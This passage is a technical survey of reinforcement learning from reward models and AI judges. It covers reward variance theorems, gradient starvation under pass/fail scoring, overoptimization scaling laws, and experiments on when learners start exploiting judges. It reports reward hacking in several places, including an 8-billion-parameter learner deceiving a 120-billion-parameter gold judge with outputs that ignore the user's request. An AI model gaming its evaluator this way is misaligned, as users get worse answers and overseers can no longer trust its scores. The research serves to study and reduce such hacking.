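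Two further theorems assume a tabular learner. One shows that, whatever the learner's starting point, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost wholly inaccurate one makes it rise fast. The accurate model ranks all the answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer and near-zero scores to the rest, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. The learner must still produce the good answer occasionally, because the time the theorem allows for the rise grows as that answer's starting probability falls.

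The other theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the learner. Two reward models might each reward a different good answer and give everything else the minimum. A learner that already writes the first answer fairly often learns quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a learner that favours the second answer. The proof gives both learners the same average true reward, so the result doesn't depend on one being stronger than the other.

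### The experiments

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, and treated the scores of a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They built five reward models from the same starting network, varying the share of training comparisons that used the learner's own answers. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half the prompts. This keeps the ranking of answers to each prompt but removes almost all the difference between their scores on that half.

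They rescaled each model's scores to the same overall spread across all prompts and answers. The variances below therefore show roughly what share of that spread comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on learner's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% learner's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
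| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For roughly the first pass through the training prompts, training on an imperfect proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. Accurate models also reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting model.

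After half a pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the learner's answers correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94. These figures come from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but have low reward variance, so the negative correlation is partly due to the design. In three variations with a 1-billion-parameter learner, variance alone correlated at only 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39 with the gain. The correlation was weakest where the five ordinary reward models started with similar variances.

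Razin and colleagues then trained different learners with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The figures are gains in true reward, in rescaled units.

| Learner | GRM-Gemma (2B) | GRM-Llama (3B) | Tulu (8B) | RM-Gemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

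The best teacher varied with the learner, though some of these differences are within the noise between runs. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for all three learners and produced the largest gains in its own score. It was also the least accurate on their answers, and its gains in true reward were the lowest or second lowest each time. Its high variance helped the learners change, but often in ways that didn't improve true reward.

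### Eight attempts, pass or fail

Pass/fail scoring can produce flat scores without any flaw in the evaluator. Many systems that train models to reason use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the learner answers each prompt several times and the program compares the rewards within the group. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. A group of all passes or all failures gives no gradient. With pass rate p and G answers, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

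| Pass rate | Mixed groups, 8 answers | Mixed groups, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47.4% |

A learner that succeeds 1% of the time gets no gradient from about twelve in thirteen prompts, even when the checker is flawless. The same happens at 99%, so prompts that are too easy waste as much effort as prompts that are too hard.

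Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. Llama had solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no gradient, and even with groups of 64, 17% would give none. Spending too long imitating examples before reinforcement learning can also leave a learner with little gradient. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave such learners no gradient at the worst point.

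Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that a learner that gets too little gradient from a strict checker doesn't necessarily need a weaker or more lenient one. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on school maths problems with a right-or-wrong check. In one logged run with groups of four, 69% of groups gave no gradient. Over seven runs, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4%. They then changed how training used the checker's verdicts, but kept the verdicts the same.

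| Use of the verdicts | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the group's average | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| +1 if right, −1 if wrong | 73.8% | 85.8% |

With the fixed +1 and −1, even when every answer in a group fails, the update makes those answers less likely and others more likely. Nie and colleagues prove that, on average, this raises the chance that at least one answer in a future group will be right. The gain from larger groups is harder to explain. At a given pass rate, going from four answers to eight can at most double the share of mixed groups, which seems too little to turn 28.4% into 81.7% unless early gains compound.

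Other methods also leave the checker unchanged. DAPO discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and samples new prompts until it has enough groups with mixed rewards. *MMR1* (2025) favours prompts whose rewards vary more in the first place. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes RL-ZVP, which builds a learning signal for same-reward groups from the learner's uncertainty about each token.

### Partial credit from the same judge

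Another way to restore the signal, without changing the judge's skill, is to have it give partial credit. Suppose a prompt has five requirements and the learner meets each of them 40% of the time, independently. About 1% of its answers meet all five. If the judge passes only complete answers, 7.9% of groups of eight answers will contain both passes and failures. If it instead reports the fraction of requirements met, at least two of the eight scores will differ in more than 99.9% of groups.

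A judge's strictness is therefore separate from its strength, which is how well it can tell good answers from bad. Strictness is how good an answer must be to pass and how much the judge's scores reveal about answers that fall short. A strong judge can be strict or give partial credit, and a weak judge can also be strict, rejecting everything it fails to follow.

Graded scores have helped in practice. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, turned prompts into checklists and had a language model check each item. Training on the fraction of items met raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by up to 11.1 points. A graded reward also doesn't have to come from a stronger model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes RLPR, a method that rewards the learner according to the probability it gives to the words of a reference answer. Measured against human labels on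 general questions, this reward had an AUC of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model acting as verifier. The reference answer supplied information that the learner might not have had.

Partial credit changes what the learner is aiming for, however. Dash and colleagues give a condition under which a checklist is sure to produce a more accurate update, for a failed answer, than a single pass/fail verdict:

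$$(1-q'+\alpha'\Delta)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\;\le\;1-q$$

K is the number of items, Δ is the share of them that the failed answer meets, and q′ is how often the judge correctly rejects an unmet item. α′ is q′ plus the rate at which the judge accepts met items, minus 1. The right-hand side, 1 − q, is how often the judge would wrongly pass a failed answer if it gave a single verdict. The result assumes that errors on different items are independent.

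With a five-item checklist and a judge that is right about each item 90% of the time, the guarantee covers an answer that meets two items only if the single verdict would wrongly pass such answers at least 23% of the time. For an answer that meets four, the threshold rises to 60%, because the checklist gives a lot of credit to an answer that still fails. But this condition concerns only how accurate an update is, measured against the goal of complete success. It doesn't account for whether the rewards give the learner any signal, and in GRPO a group of eight answers all correctly judged "fail" gives it none.

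The learner can also get stuck on partial success. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Razin's paper by several of the same researchers, proves that a mediocre but likely answer can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time. The push towards an answer is its probability times its advantage, so the probability of a common answer with a reward of 0.8 can grow faster than that of a rare answer with a reward of 1. The learner soon gives almost only the mediocre answer, so the reward variance collapses and the gradient vanishes.

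Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the learner to master only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success let it learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. But in some cases with one easy constraint, partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing scoring failed, so the starting pass rates alone don't determine which scheme will work.

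The source of the variance matters as well. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check facts against sources, combines several graded parts into one reward and shows that the total will almost always vary if any part does. Early in training, much of that variation came from formatting, which the learner got wrong 28% of the time. The learner still gets a gradient, but at that stage some of it teaches formatting rather than fact-checking. *Checking the Checkers* separates errors in applying a standard from errors in the standard itself, and a better judge can reduce only the first kind.

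### What dividing by the standard deviation repairs

GRPO's division by σ completely removes the flatness caused by shrinking all of a prompt's scores by the same factor. If a reward model shrinks them by a factor of 1,000, both r − r̄ and σ shrink by that factor, and the advantages stay the same. Razin and colleagues made their accurate-but-flat model by shrinking scores in this way. They trained with RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by each group's σ, and they had rescaled scores only across all prompts together. Dividing within each group would have undone the flattening, apart from rounding. Their theorem still holds for the objective it describes, but training with GRPO's division follows a different objective.

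Bay and Yearick work out the difference for pass/fail rewards. With k passes among G answers,

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and the update is σ times the contrast between right and wrong answers. Without the division it is σ² times that contrast. A group with one pass in eight then gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, while GRPO gives it 66%. In a simulation with one adjustable number per prompt, division raised the average pass rate on the initially hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, against 0.88 without it. It does nothing for a silent group, where σ is zero.

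Dividing by the standard deviation σ is risky because it treats every difference as equally meaningful. Suppose a judge gives seven answers 0.500 and one 0.501. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38, as if it had been the only pass among seven failures. This helps if the judge has noticed a slight but real improvement, but if the 0.001 is noise, the learner gets a full-sized push in a random direction. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) warns that advantages become unstable as σ approaches zero. Razin and colleagues raise a similar concern about scaling up flat rewards, since the sampled gradient may be mostly noise. In preliminary experiments, they found that rescaling didn't change their results.

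*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards, citing the theorems of Razin and colleagues as a reason to increase variance. It reports faster learning and better final performance. The theorems can't explain these gains, because they concern differences in score between answers, and noise unrelated to the answer leaves each answer's average reward unchanged. If the noise helps, it presumably does so in some other way, such as by encouraging the learner to explore.

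### The accuracy paradox

Researchers suspected that a reward model could be too accurate before the theorems appeared. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, a family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. They built each reward model on Longformer-base, a small model for long documents, and trained it to score relevance, factuality or completeness. They varied accuracy by training the reward models for between 2 and several thousand steps. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the learners did best with moderately accurate reward models.

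Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the most accurate models led to overfitting. Reward variance is another possible explanation, but it fits only part of the evidence. The best teacher's rewards varied more than the most accurate model's for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. The separate models that graded the learners were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, barely better than the most accurate reward models, so a learner could have improved in ways that neither the graders nor the reward models could detect. And because every reward model had the same architecture and size, the study provides little evidence about evaluators much stronger than these.

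### Does a stronger evaluator give flatter scores?

The finding that low reward variance slows learning implies that strong evaluators teach badly only if stronger evaluators produce lower variance, which the theorems don't show. The full version of the theorem comparing accurate and inaccurate reward models covers almost any two levels of accuracy, and either model can be the slower teacher. Razin and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming accurate reward models are inherently poor teachers.

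In their data, reward variance mostly rose with accuracy on the learner's answers. Among the five ordinary reward models, it rose from 0.314 at 58.7% accuracy to 0.630 at 66.0%, and the same pattern roughly held in two of the three variations. A model that can tell two of the learner's answers apart would be expected to score them differently. Variance fell as accuracy on the dataset's answers rose, but the model with the lowest variance had never seen the learner's answers in training, so unfamiliarity is a more likely cause than excessive skill.

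ArmoRM comes closest to a counterexample. It set the standard for the other models, yet even without any flattening its variance was 0.256, lower than that of all five models trained on its preferences. About three quarters of its spread was between prompts, which doesn't help a learner choose among answers to the same prompt. The other five models learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which may be why more of their spread was between such answers. If so, the difference comes from training rather than capability.

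Under pass/fail scoring, a stronger judge gives a poor learner more uniform scores because it passes fewer wrong answers. Suppose 1% of a learner's answers are right. With a perfect judge, 7.7% of groups of eight answers contain both passes and fails. A weaker judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones passes 10.8% of all answers, so about 60% of its groups are mixed, but only one in twelve of the answers it passes is right.

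If the weak judge's mistakes are random, they cancel out over many groups, and without division by σ the average gradient is 80% as large as the perfect judge's. If they are systematic, the learner moves quickly towards the wrong answers that the judge accepts. The extra variance would be useful if those answers tended to be nearly right, because accepting them would amount to giving partial credit, but a stronger judge could be used to give partial credit by design.

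## How a learner exploits a fixed evaluator, and how evaluator strength changes this

A learner that gets plenty of gradient signal can still learn to exploit its evaluator's mistakes. A frozen evaluator makes the same mistakes throughout training, so the learner has a long time to find them.

How soon a learner starts to exploit a fixed judge might depend on the gap in ability between them, or only on how good the judge is. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, calls these the gap account and the judge account. If the gap matters, a strong learner should exploit a given judge sooner than a weak one would. The Elo model of oversight from Engels and colleagues points toward this account, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) argue that hacking gets worse exactly when the judge is weaker than the learner. If only the judge matters, learners of different ability should exploit a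 given judge at about the same pace. Experiments that vary only the judge can't separate the two accounts, because making a judge larger usually improves both its skill and its strength relative to the learner.

### Overoptimization curves

Most later work builds on a measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then used each one to train a learner with 1.2 billion parameters.

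The score from the training reward model kept climbing. The gold reward climbed too, but then levelled off and fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. They found that a simple formula fits the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

R is the gold reward in standard deviations above its starting level, and d measures how far the learner π has moved from its state before training, π_init. The constants α and β differ between set-ups. Roughly, α reflects how much the gold reward rises for a given distance, and β reflects how fast the evaluator's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues found the formula by trying several, and it probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

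The gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 throughout.

| KL distance | d | Gold reward, β = 0.5 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 49 | 7 | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 | 0.79 |

Lowering β by a fifth moves the peak from a KL distance of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. The two columns barely differ early in training, so it would be hard to tell from a short run which evaluator was safer to train against.

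Gao and colleagues could fit all their reward models with the same α, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. A learner could therefore be trained further against a larger reward model before the gold reward peaked, and the peak was higher.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports a similar pattern in best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. This method draws n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The formula for this case is d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL distance. The KL distance depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

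Random noise alone can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the training score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers that score two points higher then raises the true reward by one point on average. The other point is noise, but the true reward never goes down. A fall requires errors that get worse as answers become less like the ones the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that was trained only on data in which longer answers were better, and so keeps rewarding length when extra length no longer helps. They attribute the β term mainly to such errors.

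In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimization about equally well, whether their accuracy came from size or from more training data. The researchers call this weak evidence, but it suggests that size matters mainly because it makes the evaluator more accurate.

Gao and colleagues also compared their 1.2-billion-parameter learner with a 6-billion-parameter one, using a reward model with only 12 million parameters. The learners were 100 and 500 times the size of this evaluator. The larger learner gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the difference between training score and gold reward was also almost the same. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The researchers had expected the larger learner to overoptimize faster, as the gap account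 would predict. However, they tested only two learner sizes, and they warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate an evaluator deliberately.

A KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as early stopping would have, but it didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance or make the reward model harder to exploit. Replacing the evaluator might help more. If the fitted constants stay the same for each new reward model and the distances add up, using k reward models in turn over a total distance d adds βd log k to the gold reward. In the invented example with β = 0.5, a learner that travels a distance of 4 ends with a gold reward of 1.23 against one frozen model, but 4 if the model is replaced after each unit of distance. This is a calculation, not an experimental result.

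### Larger reward models

These results are from 2022, and the largest reward model used for training had only 2.5 times as many parameters as the learner. Later studies used wider gaps in size.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter learner with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. Before this training, the learner averaged 50.7 on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The smaller reward model raised the average to between 52.0 and 53.1, depending on the training algorithm and the number of answers per prompt. The larger one raised it to between 53.5 and 53.9, a modest improvement for three and a half times the parameters.

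The smaller reward model had a clear advantage on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality in Chinese. Gradient starvation could explain this, but Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model had overfitted noise in the preference data. Their explanation fits the reasoning results better, because both reward models were trained on the same mix of data and the larger one gave the same learner a usable signal on tasks with right or wrong answers.

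They also held the reward model fixed and varied the learner. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter learner to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter learner. Gains also shrank with learner size under a 200-billion-parameter reward model. The learners furthest below their evaluator therefore gained the most, which is the opposite of what starvation would produce. This doesn't fully support the gap account, however, because a better learner has less left to gain from any evaluator.

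In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter learner with reward models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, the learner increased its reward mainly by writing longer answers, and its score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, depended heavily on whether the scoring controlled for style. With the largest, answer length was much more stable, and the learner achieved the best ArenaHard results when the scoring controlled for style. It also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition than the learner trained with the smallest reward model, although their coding results differed by less than 1%.

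Wang and colleagues partly offset the weakness of a small reward model by changing how they averaged the loss over tokens and by limiting extreme rewards. With these changes, training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model stayed stable for 950 steps instead of 350, and the learner's ArenaHard score, without style control, rose from 46.6 to 50.8. The same changes didn't improve results with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, though they tested this on a different learner.

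*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied both the judge and the learner on a story-writing task. The study used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as the gold judge, and trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its preferences. Each learner wrote two stories per prompt, and the judge picked one. Online direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the winner more likely relative to the loser. ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected an earlier version of the paper, according to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*.

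When judges answered without reasoning, larger judges produced better results for a 4-billion-parameter learner. Averaged over each run's five best checkpoints, the learner's Elo rating under the gold judge was 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. A learner rated 1630 would be expected to win about 72% of comparisons against one rated 1467. The pattern was less regular when judges reasoned before answering, and the learner's rating was slightly lower with the 14-billion-parameter judge (1437) than with the 8-billion-parameter one (1488).

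Raychev and colleagues interpret the gold ratings cautiously. The gold judge belongs to the same model family as the judges it trained, and in one set-up 94% of a learner's stories at its highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. They also asked a different, much larger model to compare 80 pairs of stories by learners with reasoning and non-reasoning judges. It preferred the story by the learner with the non-reasoning judge in 42 pairs, close to an even split. This doesn't directly test the effect of judge size, but it shows that learners rated higher by the gold judge may not be rated higher by a different judge.

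### Does a much larger evaluator starve the learner?

No experiment in this group shows gradient starvation from an evaluator far larger than its learner. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a reward model ten times the learner's size gave the best and steadiest training. In the two results that favour a smaller evaluator, on AlignBench and among the reasoning judges for stories, that evaluator was still at least as large as the learner.

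However, several of these methods would have hidden starvation. Hou and colleagues divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, which undoes any uniform shrinking of the scores. Online DPO goes further by using only the judge's choice of winner, so the size of the update doesn't depend on whether the judge rated one story slightly better or much better. Starvation could still occur if the judge couldn't choose, and the training program does discard pairs when the verdict flips with the order of the stories. The experiments show that larger evaluators can still rank a small learner's answers usefully, but they provide less evidence about what would happen if training used a large evaluator's raw scores.

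### Reasoning as a form of strength

Judges can also become stronger by reasoning for longer, without adding parameters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general chatbot instructions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers. They then used the smaller judges to train three learners with between 4 and 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

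Liu and colleagues first used judges that gave a score immediately, with 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Most learners eventually got the highest possible score from their judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges generally delayed this and allowed a higher peak gold score, as the curves from 2022 would suggest, but none prevented the decline. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried with the largest judge.

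The result changed when judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters reasoned first. The learners' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a learner had earned its high gold scores by deceiving the gold judge as well, with outputs that didn't do what the user had asked. Similar outputs scored very well on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, and changing the gold judge's instructions didn't solve the problem.

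An 8-billion-parameter learner had thus found a way to fool a 120-billion-parameter model that never scored its answers during training, so using a much larger evaluator does not guarantee safety. The smaller judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and may have picked up some of the same blind spots, which the learner could then find by trial and error.

Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge before training any learner. (The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, times 100.)

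| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Outcome for the learners |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Gold scores fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Gold scores fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Gold scores stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the gold judge | 85.9 | High gold scores |
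| 8B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the gold judge | 89.3 | High gold scores |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed, and the one with the lowest was among those that produced high gold scores. Access to the gold judge's reasoning explains the pattern, while size and agreement do not. However, a judge that reasons like the gold judge would probably also guide a learner towards whatever the gold judge overrates.

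Among the judges that had imitated the gold judge, longer reasoning helped. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, which used an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning before giving a score. Their agreement with the gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Learners exploited the judge with the shortest reasoning most severely, and those trained with the longest-reasoning judge earned the highest gold scores on average. Because the three judges were the same size, this is fairly clean evidence that a judge's skill matters apart from its size, if one accepts the gold judge as the measure of skill.

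Raychev and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their reasoning judges predicted the gold judge's preferences more accurately at every size, but learners trained with the non-reasoning judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter judge and an 8-billion-parameter learner, the difference was about 300 Elo points.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and reasoning judges trained that way also failed for Liu and colleagues. The studies also used different gold judges. Liu's reasoned at length and favoured learners trained by reasoning judges, while Raychev's answered immediately and favoured learners trained by judges that also answered immediately. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a training judge may look good partly because it shares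 the gold judge's preferences, and neither study used human graders to rule this out.

The story-writing study also has the best evidence in this group for the gap account. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest learners were still near their best ratings when the recorded training ended at about step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter learner peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. This pattern would be expected if stronger learners found the judge's weaknesses sooner. But under a non-reasoning judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter learner kept improving until step 450 and reached the highest rating in the study. It is hard to see why the gap would determine when learners peak under one kind of judge but not the other.

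### Separating the gap from the judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports an experiment designed to address this dispute. In Wang's crossed design, several judges each train more than one learner, so that some pairings have similar gaps between judge and learner but different judges. The learners were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which could solve 33% and 61% of held-out school maths problems, respectively. The eight judges came from four model families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang did two to four training runs for each of the 12 judge–learner pairings.

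The judges saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say immediately whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward was the calibrated probability of "yes". There was no KL penalty.

For each pairing, Wang set a passing score that let through 80% of the learner's right answers before training. The question was then how many wrong answers would learn to pass. If FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers above the passing score at the start and FPR the share later on, the fooled fraction is

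$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

With the smaller learner and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 26.5% to about 86%, which gives an h of about 0.81. Wang measures the depth of hacking by the plateau, which is the average of h over steps 101 to 150, and the pace by the number of steps until h reaches a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5.

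The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. One got every step right except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. In most pairings, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones.

Wang measured the gap as logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), AUC is computed on the learner's answers before training, and accuracy is the share of problems the learner solves. Before training any learner with the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang chose two comparisons, each between two pairings, for which the gap account and the judge account predict different orders.

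| Learner and Qwen judge | Gap | Judge's AUC | Steps until h reached 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B with 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B with 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B with 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B with 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

The first two rows form one pair and the last two the other. In each pair, the learner fooled the judge with the larger gap sooner, by a factor of 3.5 in one pair and 1.9 in the other, and to a greater degree. A bigger lead therefore didn't protect the judge in either pair. The judge with the higher AUC took longer to fool in both.

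Comparing the two learners under the same judge gives a similar picture. The larger learner did not fool the judges more, even though its answers were harder to grade, as shown by the lower AUC of all four judges in this comparison. Its plateau was clearly lower than the smaller learner's with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge (0.65 against 0.82) and about the same or slightly lower with two of the others. With the 7-billion-parameter judge its plateau was higher (0.41 against 0.37), but this difference vanished once Wang corrected for right answers that the marking program had misread.

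One planned test did favour the gap account. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger learner reached an h of 0.5 after about 90 steps and the smaller one after an estimated 192. But 0.5 is just above the level where h settled under this judge, so small fluctuations determined when, or whether, a run crossed it. At a threshold of 0.3, the times were 45 and 49 steps, too close to tell apart.

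### Across all twelve pairings

Wang also calculated rank correlations over the 12 pairings, with 95% intervals.

| | With the judge's AUC | With the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Steps until h reached 0.3 | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

Judges with a higher AUC were hacked less, and this is the only one of the four correlations whose interval excludes zero. But AUC left much of the variation in hacking unexplained. With the smaller learner, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC (0.844 and 0.842), but their plateaus were 0.82 and 0.67.

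The plateau varied widely with the judge's model family. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the plateau with the smaller learner was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. Each judge had 15 or 16 times as many parameters as the learner, so the parameter gap can't explain a spread this wide. Within each family the larger judge had the lower plateau, although the OLMo-2 difference was barely distinguishable from zero. The Llama judges of different sizes also came from different releases, as did the OLMo-2 judges.

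Qwen3-0.6B was the only judge smaller than its learner, with 0.4 times the learner's 1.5 billion parameters. The learner took 18 steps to reach an h of 0.3 with this judge and 17 with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, so it exploited the smaller judge no sooner. With both judges, h plateaued above 0.96, which left almost no room for a difference in how far the learner exploited them. The smaller judge also solved nearly as many problems as the learner (58.5% compared with 61%), so the comparison provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than their learners.

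### What the gold-reward control adds

The high plateau is more worrying because the learners showed little or no improvement at maths while they fooled the judges. Accuracy on held-out problems, measured on the learner's single most likely answer, rose by no more than 4 percentage points on average in any of the 12 pairings. Under the weakest judges it fell from 33% to 9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and to 2% with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge.

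The training recipe, rather than the judges, could have caused this lack of progress, so Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger learner's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6 that excludes zero, so the judges had caused its lack of progress. The smaller learner's accuracy rose by 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so it may not have learned much in 150 steps even with a perfect evaluator.

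The same runs can be used to check for gradient starvation. When the smaller learner sampled its answers at random during training, its accuracy started at about 23%. It peaked at 31% with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 39% with the 3-billion-parameter judge, and 47% with either the 7-billion-parameter judge or the correct answers as the reward. Wang's checks suggest that most of this improvement came from the learner settling on the answers to which it already gave the highest probability, not from new ability. Still, a starved learner wouldn't have changed in this way, and the 7-billion-parameter judge, with 15 times the learner's parameters, produced the largest change of the three judges.

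### Why the dispute isn't settled

The most important comparison is between the two columns of correlations, and the difference between them is not quite distinguishable from zero. For the plateau, the correlation with AUC is stronger than the correlation with the gap by 0.38, but the interval for this difference runs from 0 to 0.95. The interval for pace also touches zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the 12 pairings share judges and learners and so aren't independent.

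The two measures are also nearly the same. The gap is the logit of the AUC minus a constant for each learner, so with only two learners there is little room for them to disagree. An AUC measured on a particular learner's answers also depends on the learner as well as the judge. If a learner moved beyond what the judge can grade, the judge's AUC would fall, and that fall would count as evidence for the judge account.

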